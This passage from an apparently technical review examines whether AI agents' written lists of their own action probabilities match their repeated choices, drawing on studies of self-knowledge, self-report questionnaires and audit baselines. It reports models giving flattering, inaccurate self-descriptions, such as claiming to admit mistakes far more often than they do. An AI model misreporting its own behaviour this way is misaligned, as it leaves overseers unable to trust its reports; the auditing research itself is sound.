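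Averaging converges slowly, though. Three such lists leave a 95% margin of error of about 39 percentage points on Search, and 20 lists leave about 15. Counting the agent's choices in 20 runs would leave about 20. So when the reasoning largely settles the choice, an auditor who can collect enough lists could count choices instead with little more effort, and counts don't depend on the agent describing itself correctly. Averaging helps more with errors that vary from list to list, such as a forgotten candidate.

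A model can also write out a series of sample picks, such as ABBBAABD, for a program to count. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this format with a written list of probabilities and with token probabilities. The models described how groups of people answer survey questions. For GPT-4, the average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.229 with a list, 0.278 with a series of 30 picks and 0.550 with token probabilities. An even split across the answers had a distance of 0.363.

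The run does worse partly because it is short. Even 30 perfect draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average, and in an audit, 30 picks would miss a one-in-100 action about three times in four. The picks also aren't independent, so the usual margin of error for independent runs doesn't apply. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which tests how models randomise on request, asks for several responses in one prompt and finds that the second seems to compensate for the first.

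Meister and colleagues' ranking is weak evidence about fidelity, because it measures how well a model describes other people. If an agent answers immediately at temperature 1, its token probabilities are its choice probabilities. These scored poorly in the ranking, which means that the model itself would not answer as the survey group does. The written list scores better because it departs from the model's own behaviour towards the group's. Kambhatla and colleagues found a similar gap. On average, written lists scored 80 out of 100 for how well they matched survey answers, while distributions built from five repeated answers scored 64.

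Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, chose written percentages based on Meister and colleagues' comparison. That is sensible in a study of how well models match national opinion. An auditor who chose the format for the same reason would be relying on its accuracy at describing other people, when the audit is about the agent's own choices.

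Another option is to ask for words and convert them into numbers afterwards. In *IDEA*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a model rate outcomes on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm starts with numbers for these steps from the psychology literature, then adjusts the numbers and a statistical model of the decisions in turn until both settle. The researchers argue that language models use such words more consistently than exact figures, and report 87.6% agreement in ordering across 7,680 pairs of cases.

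However, they apply the method only to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The numbers also come from fitting the model's verbal ratings rather than counting its choices. And with only seven steps, an agent can hardly distinguish an action it takes one time in 100 from one it takes one time in 1,000.

### Three hundred answers and one airport

A pilot in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (October 2026) shows how far a model's probability list can diverge from its repeated choices. The researchers wanted the model's probabilities for 300 destination airports. They ruled out token probabilities, partly because an airport code can take several tokens, so each distribution would need 300 to 900 passes through the model.

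They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, in 300 separate calls, to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2 the model named Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1 it named O'Hare in 97% of replies and Chicago Midway in the rest. Its written lists covered 35 destinations at temperature 0.2 and 34 at temperature 1. The paper's text attributes these totals to a single call, but its table pools about 20 lists, and in the main experiment one list for Indianapolis contained 19 destinations.

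At temperature 0.2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the lists and the single choices was 0.64 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The single choice was always O'Hare, so this implies that the lists gave O'Hare a probability of roughly 0.18 and that the total variation distance was about 0.82.

The paper considers the single choices a failure because they give almost no information about the other airports, and it uses written lists from then on. But for an auditor studying an agent whose job is to name one destination, 300 identical answers are a good measurement of P*, and the list is badly wrong.

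However, the two prompts may not be equivalent. The paper's standard list prompt is about travel plans for the next 12 months, and someone who would always name Chicago first might still visit several other cities in that time. This difference may explain some of the gap, but the pilot can't show how much.

Lowering the temperature can make an agent much more likely to pick its top option, but it hardly changed the written lists. Across ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1, the highest probability in the list averaged between 0.15 and 0.18. A model normally has no information about its own temperature, so it is hard to see how its list could account for it.

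### Turning the reply into numbers

The probabilities in a model's list often don't add up to the required 1. In the same paper, only 40% of 180 lists from nine models had totals between 0.95 and 1.05. The median total was 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.29 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers divided each probability by its list's total, which treats the 0.19 missing from Llama 3.3 70B's median total as an arithmetic error. The model might instead have left that probability for the airports it didn't name.

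It still seems worth telling the agent to make its probabilities total 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which tests confidence in answers, reports that removing this instruction harmed calibration, although rescaling the probabilities in code instead sometimes worked even better on hard tasks. Removing a "None of the above" option also lowered performance, especially for smaller models. In an agent's list, the equivalent option would be taking none of the listed actions.

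The airport lists often left out candidates. Depending on the departure airport, Llama 3.3 70B named 15 to 19 destinations in a single list but 32 to 43 across 20 lists. A destination missing from one list, and so counted as zero, therefore often had a positive probability in another. Unlike the ToolBench prompt, the airport prompt did not require an entry for every option.

Agents in OASIS could plausibly omit actions too, because the example list in the Twitter prompt leaves out two of the six available actions (reposting and quoting a post) and its probabilities still total 1. A program that treats a missing entry as zero would rule out an action that the agent may sometimes take.

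Some replies don't contain a readable list. Llama 3.1 8B scattered its entries through a holiday itinerary, wrote sentences instead of JSON, or ran past the length limit. The first parser could read its lists for only 3 of 20 traveller profiles. A more tolerant parser and a higher length limit recovered the lists for all 20 profiles, and the number of different destinations rose from 27 to 131.

Mistral Small asked for clarification so often that only 20 of 179 attempts gave a usable list, and those 20 may not be typical of the rest. Some models wrote full airport names instead of codes, so lists in different formats appeared to disagree completely until the researchers converted the names.

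A program can also hide such failures. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) substitutes 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No" when a model's written probabilities are not in the expected format. This did no harm there because it happened in fewer than one case in 1,000. If a model failed as often as Llama 3.1 8B did, most of the data would be these default values, which would look like indecision.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100 and found that the models favored round numbers. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 68% of the time. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

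Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 better separated right answers from wrong ones, but an auditor can't simply copy that scale, because steps of five percentage points can't represent a one-in-100 action. Agents may round their action probabilities in the same way, turning 0.03 into 0.05 or 0, but Dai and Wang did not test lists of action probabilities.

Models may also copy numbers from the prompt, but this is unconfirmed. Both of Huang and colleagues' OASIS prompts include an example list with the numbers 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. If a model's lists cluster around those values, the auditor can change the numbers in the example and check whether the model's lists change to match.

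The order of the candidates had a modest effect on written lists in the one test covered here. The October 2026 researchers shuffled the 300 airports into 15 orders. The highest probability in the list varied by about 10% of its average, and O'Hare stayed in the top five every time. Foster's models often switched their choice completely when the order changed. The models and tasks differ, but an agent that behaved both ways would write nearly the same list for every order even though its choices changed with the order.

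### Why a repeatable list can still be wrong

Huang and colleagues ran the same tasks three times and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the lists from different runs.

| Environment | Model | First step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| ALFWorld | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.077 | 0.460 |

Only the first-step figures measure repeatability, because the later steps follow different histories. To measure it at a later step, an auditor would have to save one history and ask the agent for several lists from that same point. Huang and colleagues attribute ToolBench's lower overall figure to its more constrained choice of actions, but they also used a different model in each environment, so the difference could be due to the model.

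An average of 0.07, about the gap between the two columns of the ticket table, could also come from many identical lists and a few that disagree sharply.

Repeatability varies with the model. For the airport lists, the average divergence between runs was 0.48 nats for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.17 for the 70B model and 0.15 for the 405B model. The maximum possible divergence is 0.69 nats, so two lists from the smallest model had little in common even at temperature 0.2.

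Getting a similar list again also depends on keeping the text identical. Huang and colleagues had a model reword 2,326 ALFWorld observations without changing the facts, and the average KL divergence between the original and new lists was 3.2. Without rewording, they report a divergence of exactly zero. Lists sampled separately at temperature 1 would hardly ever match that well, so they seem to have compared each original list with itself. Some of the 3.2 is probably ordinary variation between lists, but it is unclear how much.

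Suppose now that an auditor elicits two lists from one situation, and write each as the true distribution plus two kinds of error:

$$P_1 = P^* + b + e_1, \qquad P_2 = P^* + b + e_2$$

Here b is an error that both lists share, and e₁ and e₂ are errors that vary from one list to the next. Subtracting one list from the other cancels b and leaves e₁ − e₂, so the comparison can't detect the shared error, however large it is. The agent would produce such an error if it habitually gave recommendations when the auditor wanted predictions, or if it copied numbers from an example. Averaging more lists doesn't help, because it shrinks only the errors that vary.

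Disagreement between lists is more informative. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1,P^*) + \mathrm{TV}(P_2,P^*)$$

If one list gives Search 0.50 and another gives it 0.20, the lists are at least 0.30 apart, so at least one of them must be 0.15 or more from the true distribution. An auditor can therefore reject an agent's lists for disagreeing with each other, but lists that agree may still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's airport lists differed from one another by about 0.25 bits on average, while in the pilot they were 0.64 bits away from the destination the model named.

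## Comparing the written list with the agent's behaviour

One direct way to test a written list is to run the agent repeatedly from the same situation and compare its choices with the list. The October 2026 airport pilot came close to doing this, although the agent may have been asked different things in the two prompts.

Most other studies provide less direct evidence. The most relevant of them compare a model's description of its possible answers with the answers it gives. Studies of agents' general habits are less relevant to a single decision, and personality questionnaires are less relevant still. Tests of how well models describe other people don't measure self-knowledge, but they help explain why a list can be wrong.

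### Can a model summarise its own answers?

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduced SelfReflect, a test that scores how faithfully a text describes the range of answers a model would give to a question. Under this test, a perfect summary is as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large sample of its earlier answers.

Suppose the question is "What is the main city of France?" and the model usually says Paris but sometimes Marseille. The test collects 50 answers and a summary, then draws a fresh answer and hides one word of it. A second language model, the judge, guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary mentions only Paris, the judge will be surer of Paris with the summary than with the answers, and the size of that difference counts against the summary. In symbols,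 the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W\big(p_J(B_i \mid q, s, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid q, a_{1:50}, B_{-i})\big)\right]$$

where q is the question, s the summary, a the 50 sampled answers, B the fresh answer, i the position of the hidden word and p_J the judge's probabilities. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The average runs over questions, fresh answers and hidden words, and lower is better.

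Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score against summaries of known quality. In 94% of cases, a good summary scored higher than one that left out some possibilities. The score was less sensitive to relative frequency, which matters most for a probability list. In 83% of cases, a summary with percentages scored higher than one that joined the same options with "or". So the score is fairly noisy on a single question, but averages over a thousand questions should be reliable.

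They then had 16 models summarise their own answers to factual questions in several ways. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for five of them.

| Model | Single most likely answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
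| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

The baseline in the first column is the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, without describing the distribution. Asking for a summary of all the possible answers did worse than the baseline for 11 of the 16 models, and asking the model to reason first did worse for 13. Four models trained to reason at length also did worse than the baseline when they wrote summaries unaided.

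When the summaries failed, they consistently showed more variety than the sampled answers. Kirchhof and colleagues found that on 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summary offered several answers although its sampled answers all agreed. An agent's probability list with the same fault would give 0.10 or 0.15 to actions the agent never takes, and the airport lists seem to do this.

One explanation is that the models were describing what might be true instead of what they would say. The plain prompt invites this by asking for a summary of all possible answer options. The explanation also fits a result from one set of factual questions, where the reasoned summaries included the correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the single most likely answer. The summaries were also about three times as long, which gave them more chances to include it. Still, a summary can include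 the correct answer more often while describing the model's own answers less accurately.

The last column shows the scores when the same model first saw 20 of its own answers and then summarised them. The score improved for 15 of the 16 models and stayed level for the smallest. On a separate set of questions, summaries written this way scored 88 for Qwen2.5 72B, and people who summarised the same model's answers by hand scored 90. The models can evidently describe a distribution decently, but they seem not to know their own until someone shows it to them.

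An auditor gains little from the last step, though. A program can count 20 choices from a short list of tools, and the agent's summary can only add errors. Summaries are more useful for free text, where every answer may be different. A good SelfReflect score from a few samples also doesn't mean the probabilities are accurate. Ten samples scored almost as well as 20 in this test, but ten runs leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points for an action the agent takes half the time.

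SelfReflect tests open-weight models from 2025 or earlier on trivia questions. Newer models may predict their own behaviour more accurately, and an agent's choice among five tools may be easier to predict than a free-text answer.

### What agents say they usually do

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from agents carrying out tasks. Eighteen models each did 86 everyday tasks three times, with web search, a code tool and a simulated user who could answer questions and request changes. A language model then labelled each run on 23 habits, such as when the agent asks the user questions and how it responds when the user points out a problem.

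Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit, ten times, with the options reshuffled. The instructions were to report what the model usually does, "not what an ideal assistant should do". On average, the answer a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The match rate ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

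The table shows some of the most common self-reports, pooled across the 14 models, and how often the models behaved that way when the situation arose.

| Habit | Share of self-reports | Share of observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tailors the answer to the user's details | 100% | 95.9% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Presents a conclusion with its uncertainty or limits | 100% | 31.3% |
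| Explicitly admits its own mistake | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Presents a checkable result without checking it | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Applies the user's constraints inconsistently | 67.9% | 27.4% |

The models may be reporting what a good assistant would do. Song and colleagues call desirability an interpretation made after seeing the results, and say that the comparison alone doesn't establish a general bias. The last two rows support this caution, because no one considers it desirable to lose track of a user's constraints, yet that fault appeared much more often in the models' reports than in their behaviour.

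The two columns also can't be compared directly, because the models picked one typical behaviour each time instead of stating probabilities. Even if the ticket agent knew that it searches 70 times in 100, it should answer "search" all ten times when asked what it typically does. The 73.5-point gap between 96.4% and 22.9% therefore doesn't measure calibration error. It still reflects an error, because admitting a mistake was a top self-report for all 14 models but the most common behaviour for only one.

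Song and colleagues also measured the similarity between the full set of self-reports and the observed behaviour, as one minus the total variation distance. The self-reports averaged 0.479, while uniformly random answers would have averaged 0.581. The measure penalises models for giving the same answer ten times, as the question encourages them to, so the low score is less damning than it looks.

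A rough calculation shows that this doesn't explain everything. If a model always named its most common behaviour, its similarity score would equal that behaviour's frequency. That frequency averaged 0.595 across the four open-weight models for which the paper reports it, but their self-reports scored 0.434. The models were therefore often, and consistently, naming the wrong behaviour.

Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the labels. The labelling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in about 84% of the cases they checked. Unstable behaviour probably doesn't explain the mismatch. When the researchers built profiles from two separate halves of the tasks, they could match a model's profile from one half to its profile from the other about 90% of the time, which suggests that the agents do have consistent habits to report.

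For the four open-weight models, the team also asked the question without multiple-choice options and computed the probability each model assigned to the text of each possible description. The most probable description matched the model's most common behaviour for only 28.3% of habits. A model that assigns a high probability to a sentence about searching is evidently not always likely to search.

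The main difference from an audit is that the questionnaire was about behaviour in general. An auditor asks at step 7 of buying a ticket, when the agent can see the whole conversation so far. The agent then has much more information, and might predict its next action well even if it has a poor idea of its habits.

### Does a model know itself better than other models?

An agent can describe its behaviour accurately without any special knowledge of itself. Most assistants would search for flights before paying, so a list that ranks searching above paying will usually be roughly right whichever model writes it. To test whether a model uses special knowledge of itself, researchers compare its predictions of its own behaviour with predictions that don't depend on being that model.

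Hu and Levy (2023), cited by Meister and colleagues, found that prompting a model for the probability of a statement can give a different result from reading its token probabilities. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They also trained other models on records of the same behaviour to make the same predictions. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, but only on fairly simple tasks.

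Training models to predict themselves may matter. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without this training. A model's answers about language predicted its own token probabilities no better than would be expected from a very similar model.

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song and colleagues compared each model's self-report with its own behaviour as an agent, and then with the behaviour of the 13 other models. They scored each comparison as the percentage of habits for which the most common self-report matched the most common behaviour.

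| Model giving the self-report | Match with its own behaviour | Average match with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8 | 46.2 |
| Mean of all 14 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

On average, each self-report fit the other models almost as well as the model that wrote it. The difference was 2.2 points, or half a habit out of 23. On the similarity measure it was only 0.003 (0.479 against 0.476). Most of what the models wrote apparently described AI assistants in general, and six of the 14 models described the others better than themselves.

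Claude Opus 5 is the exception, with an advantage of between five and six habits. That is hard to dismiss, though some variation is to be expected among 14 models. It still got ten of the 23 habits wrong. The test also can't show whether a model somehow consults its own tendencies or learned a description of itself during training. A learned description could become outdated as soon as someone changed the agent's instructions or tools.

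For many audits this distinction hardly matters, because a list that predicts the agent's choices is useful even if a different model could have written it. The distinction matters when the auditor is looking for something unusual about this agent. For example, the ticket agent modifies a booking one time in 100, perhaps because of an odd phrase in its instructions, and a generic account of how booking agents behave would leave that out.

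An auditor can easily run the same check by giving the saved situation to a second model, asking it what the first agent would do, and comparing both lists with the reruns. If the second model's list is as close to the reruns as the agent's own list, the agent's account has added no information about the agent.

### Reliable questionnaires that don't predict behaviour

Studies of personality traits are weaker evidence because they cover broad tendencies such as caution, and usually test whether questionnaire scores rank models correctly. A model's answers could place it wrongly in a ranking of caution even if it can give an accurate probability that it will search next.

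A common objection to such studies is that human personality tests may not suit language models. To address this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of 300.

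The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Vague behaviour doesn't explain this, because the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models. The self-reports failed most clearly on caution. People agreed relatively well about which models were cautious, but the models' reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

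Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although the interval includes zero. But self-reported wordiness hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The questionnaire passed every usual test of consistency. Scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, so each model's self-description was almost the same every time, even though it was only weakly related to the model's behaviour.

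Contreras also found that, on a trait covering helpful, adaptable replies, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from a panel of language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was just significant in a single test (p = 0.04), and with 25 models it could partly be chance. But it suggests that a language model judging whether an agent acted as it said it would may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. An auditor can avoid this by counting tool calls in a log instead of using a judge.

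In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing individual choices. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had 25 models advise the user which to take. In one dilemma, the user must decide within five minutes whether to book a discounted trip, without having checked their savings or work schedule.

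The comparison of advice with self-reports used only dilemmas on which people were divided, because even a cautious model might reasonably recommend the impulsive action when it is obviously right. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-reports also often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive.

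These results are still averages over many dilemmas, and the models were advising someone else. But the self-report statements were also about giving advice, and the researchers derived each dilemma from a particular statement, so a mismatch is harder to attribute to a badly chosen questionnaire.

### Good descriptions of people can be bad self-reports

Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that written lists were closer to human survey answers than token probabilities were. The same pattern has since appeared in other tasks. For an auditor, it is evidence against treating a list as a self-report.

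In their simplest experiment, Meister and colleagues told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads, then had it simulate a flip. When the model wrote out the probabilities, they stayed close to the figure in the prompt, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from it. The written list therefore described the coin accurately but was often a poor guide to what the model would output if asked for one flip.

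In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using recent models and data from economic games, such as one in which a player divides money with someone else. They repeatedly showed each model the rules and asked for a choice. Separately, they asked it once for the whole distribution of human choices. They scored both the model's choices and its stated distribution against real players' choices using the Wasserstein distance, with the available choices scaled from 0 to 100.

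| Model | Distance from people, repeated choices | Distance from people, written distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.40 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.31 |

The first four models, which are general-purpose, were far better at describing people than at behaving like them. Their choices vary too little. Across the benchmark's nine tasks of this kind, the spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was about half that of the human responses. In the game of dividing money, all nine proprietary models had the same distance from people, 25.8, as would happen if each of them made the same offer nearly every time.

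These results put a lower limit on the distance between the written distribution and the model's own choices. Claude Opus 5's repeated choices are 26.7 from people's choices and its written distribution is 8.85 from them, so by the triangle inequality its choices and its written distribution must be at least 17.85 apart. The written distribution is therefore a poor account of its own play. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's lists in Meister and colleagues' survey study were on average at least 0.32 in total variation from its token probabilities.

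Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern. Its choices vary almost as much as people's do, but its written distributions were the worst in the comparison. By the triangle inequality, its written distribution and its choices differ by at least 15 points. Huang, Xie and colleagues report that models trained on human behaviour tend to do better when sampled than when asked for a distribution. The error doesn't always go in the same direction, so an auditor can't correct a list by assuming that it is too spread out.

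None of these models gave a wrong answer, because the researchers had asked them about people. But an auditor's request about an agent's own choices looks much the same to a model, particularly if the agent plays a character. AgentMark's social-media agent, for instance, could describe how users with its assigned profile tend to behave, even though the agent itself nearly always likes the post in that situation.

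Results from Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest how large this error could be. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, a model's 20 sampled replies agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. If a model gave the same advice 91 times in 100 but wrote 0.50 and 0.50 because people are divided on the dilemma, its written probabilities would be off by about 0.41 in total variation. The models were told to commit to one course of action, as an agent must when it chooses a tool.

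It is still unclear whether better wording would solve this. Song and colleagues explicitly told the models to report their actual behaviour, and the models still got about half of the habits wrong.

### Baselines for a direct test

The distance between a written list and the counts of an agent's choices is hard to interpret by itself. The studies suggest several simple baselines that a list should beat to count as informative.

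One baseline puts all the probability on the agent's most common action, like the single-answer baseline in SelfReflect. For the ticket agent, this means 1 for Search and 0 for everything else, which is 0.30 from the true distribution in total variation. The agent's five elicited probabilities are also 0.30 away, so they are no better than the baseline by this measure. They do better on KL divergence, which is infinite for the baseline.

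Another baseline gives every action equal probability. In the ticket example, this baseline is 0.50 from the true distribution, so the elicited list is clearly better. The baseline could be much harder to beat for an agent with many interchangeable tools. The hardest baseline to beat is another model's list for the same situation, for the reasons that *AGENTHABIT* illustrates.

The choice of situations affects these comparisons. In SelfReflect, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half of the questions, and no summary can improve on a single answer for those questions. An audit mostly of such situations would favour the one-action baseline and reveal little about whether the agent can report a real 70–30 split. If the audit included only evenly divided choices, an agent that always wrote vague, spread-out lists would look accurate.

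It therefore makes sense to report the two kinds of situation separately. The auditor can use a small first batch of runs to find where the agent's choices vary, then compare the list with a fresh batch. Using the first batch for both would bias the comparison, because some situations would count as divided only by chance in those runs.

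## Drawing the action from the list instead of letting the agent choose

If an agent's choices don't match the probabilities it lists, a developer can have a program draw the action from the list instead, as AgentMark and related systems do. The simplest such program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the action whose stretch of the line contains it. For the ticket agent, Search covers 0 to 0.40, Book 0.40 to 0.65, Pay 0.65 to 0.80, Check-in 0.80 to 0.92, and Modify 0.92 to 1. A draw of 0.83 selects Check-in, and the model then fills in the details.

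The list is accurate by construction when the action is drawn from it, because nothing else influences the choice. But it describes a new agent, and an auditor still has to find out how similar that agent is to the original, which chose its own actions.

### Why a program has to do the drawing

Current models can't reliably write a list of action probabilities and then choose an action with those probabilities.

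Foster tested directly whether models can follow a stated probability, in a task with no opponent or prizes. The prompt named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. The nine probabilities ranged from 1/100 to 99/100, and the model made each choice in a new conversation. When the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 960 of their replies with unequal probabilities, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but six.

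Without a random number tool, all six models had an average error of at least 15.4 percentage points across the nine targets. A model would have an error of 15.4 points if it always chose the likelier letter and split its choices evenly when the probabilities were equal. The six models did far better when they could call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Average error without the tool (points) | Average error with the tool (points) | Error expected from perfect randomising (points) |
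|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

The last column is above zero because even perfect draws miss their targets a little in a finite sample, and the commercial models had fewer runs. With the tool, the models' errors are about as large as chance alone would produce, so the models can evidently use a random number correctly even though they can't generate one.

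Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same split in GPT-4o. When the model wrote out a target distribution, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.03. When it gave one sample per call, the distance was at least 0.43 under all eight prompts they tried. For a 70–30 target, it gave the likelier answer in all 200 calls. (The 0.03 is no evidence of self-knowledge, since the target came from the researchers and not from the model's own behaviour.)

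One of those prompts walked the model through a sampling algorithm, but it hardly helped. The algorithm begins with a random number, and the numbers GPT-4o produces aren't random. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Its decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If those decimals follow a bell curve, a ticket agent that used them to draw an action from its own list would book about 73% of the time instead of 25%, and search about 9% of the time instead of 40%. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70–30 split would require a temperature near 17 on some targets, but the interface allows at most 2.

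In these tests the researchers supplied the probabilities. One test in *Failure to Mix* is closer to an agent's situation because the model has to work them out itself. The prompt describes a fragment of genetic material that fits genes A and B equally well, after 1,000 earlier fragments matched A and 1,500 matched B. The model must assign the fragment so that the final totals reflect the true levels of the two genes. All five models concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A. An agent that had just listed its probabilities as 40% and 60% would presumably behave the same way.

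All of this evidence is about the trouble models have when a developer asks them to randomise to a target. It doesn't show that an agent's ordinary choices are fixed. The old ticket agent searched 70 times in 100 because its reasoning varied from run to run, without aiming for any figure.

Giving the model a random-number tool only partly fixes the problem, because the model might not use it. In Foster's matching-pennies game, Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of its decisions when the payoffs were symmetric, but in only 7% when one of Row's prizes was larger. An agent with a clear favourite might also skip the draw.

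Showing the model its earlier choices causes a different problem. Foster had models make ten choices in a row, with a probability of one third for the named letter. Gemma 4 chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. It was adjusting its later choices to reach that total, so anyone who could see the first nine choices could usually predict the tenth.

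Sampling code written by the model can also fail unnoticed. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own sampling code. The code was correct, but separate runs gave the same results. They suspect that the environment fixed the random-number generator's seed, and they propose giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls. When they put a random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more converted it into the requested distribution well enough to pass statistical tests. A program outside the model can do the same conversion with one line of arithmetic, and it always produces a draw.

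### An exact list for one draw

The model may write a different list each time it meets the same situation, especially if it reasons first. The new agent's true distribution is therefore an average over all the lists it might write:

$$P^*_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) = \sum_{\ell} \Pr(\ell \mid x)\, P_\ell(a)$$

Here x is the situation, ℓ is a list and P_ℓ(a) is the probability that the list gives to action a. Suppose the ticket agent's list gives Search 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the agent's reasoning. A logged 0.9 is then the exact probability of drawing Search from that list, but not the overall probability of Search in that situation, which averages over the lists the agent could have written.

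An auditor can estimate the overall probability of each action by averaging the lists from several runs. When a program draws the action from each list, this average approaches the new agent's true distribution as the number of runs grows, whether or not the model knows anything about itself.

AgentMark generates its random numbers from a secret key and the text of the situation, so that someone with the key can reproduce them later. If an auditor counts the new agent's choices by replaying one saved situation many times with the same key, the program will use the same random numbers every time. Whenever the model also repeats its list, the same action will come up, and the agent will look more predictable than it is. The auditor should change the key for each replay or use ordinary random numbers instead.

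Small probabilities matter more when a program draws the action from the list. An agent that chooses for itself can assign 0.02 to an action it would never take, and this doesn't affect what it does. If a program draws from the list, that action occurs 2 times in 100 on average, and the chance that it occurs at least once in 20 such steps is 33%. Kirchhof and colleagues found that models tend to describe more variety than their answers contain, so agents seem likely to give small probabilities to actions they would never take.

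The lists in AgentMark's experiments were spread out. For DeepSeek-Chat on ALFWorld, Huang and colleagues report an average entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, of 2.25 to 2.93 bits depending on the kind of chore. An even choice among roughly five to eight actions has the same entropy. The figures cover only steps where the watermark could embed something, so they leave out many steps with one dominant action. Even so, the program must often have taken an action that the model didn't rank first.

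The program may also draw an action the model hasn't prepared for. Under the ToolBench prompt, the model must write every tool's arguments in advance, but leave the final answer empty if "Finish" has a low probability. If the program draws "Finish" anyway, the task ends without an answer unless the program then prompts the model for one.

### What equal success rates can show

Huang and colleagues checked whether these changes harm performance. The table gives DeepSeek-Chat's success rates for an agent that never writes a list, for their baseline, and for the agent whose actions the watermarking program draws.

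| Tasks | No list (%) | Baseline (%) | Program draws from the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 83.1 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 94.5 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| ToolBench | 59.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

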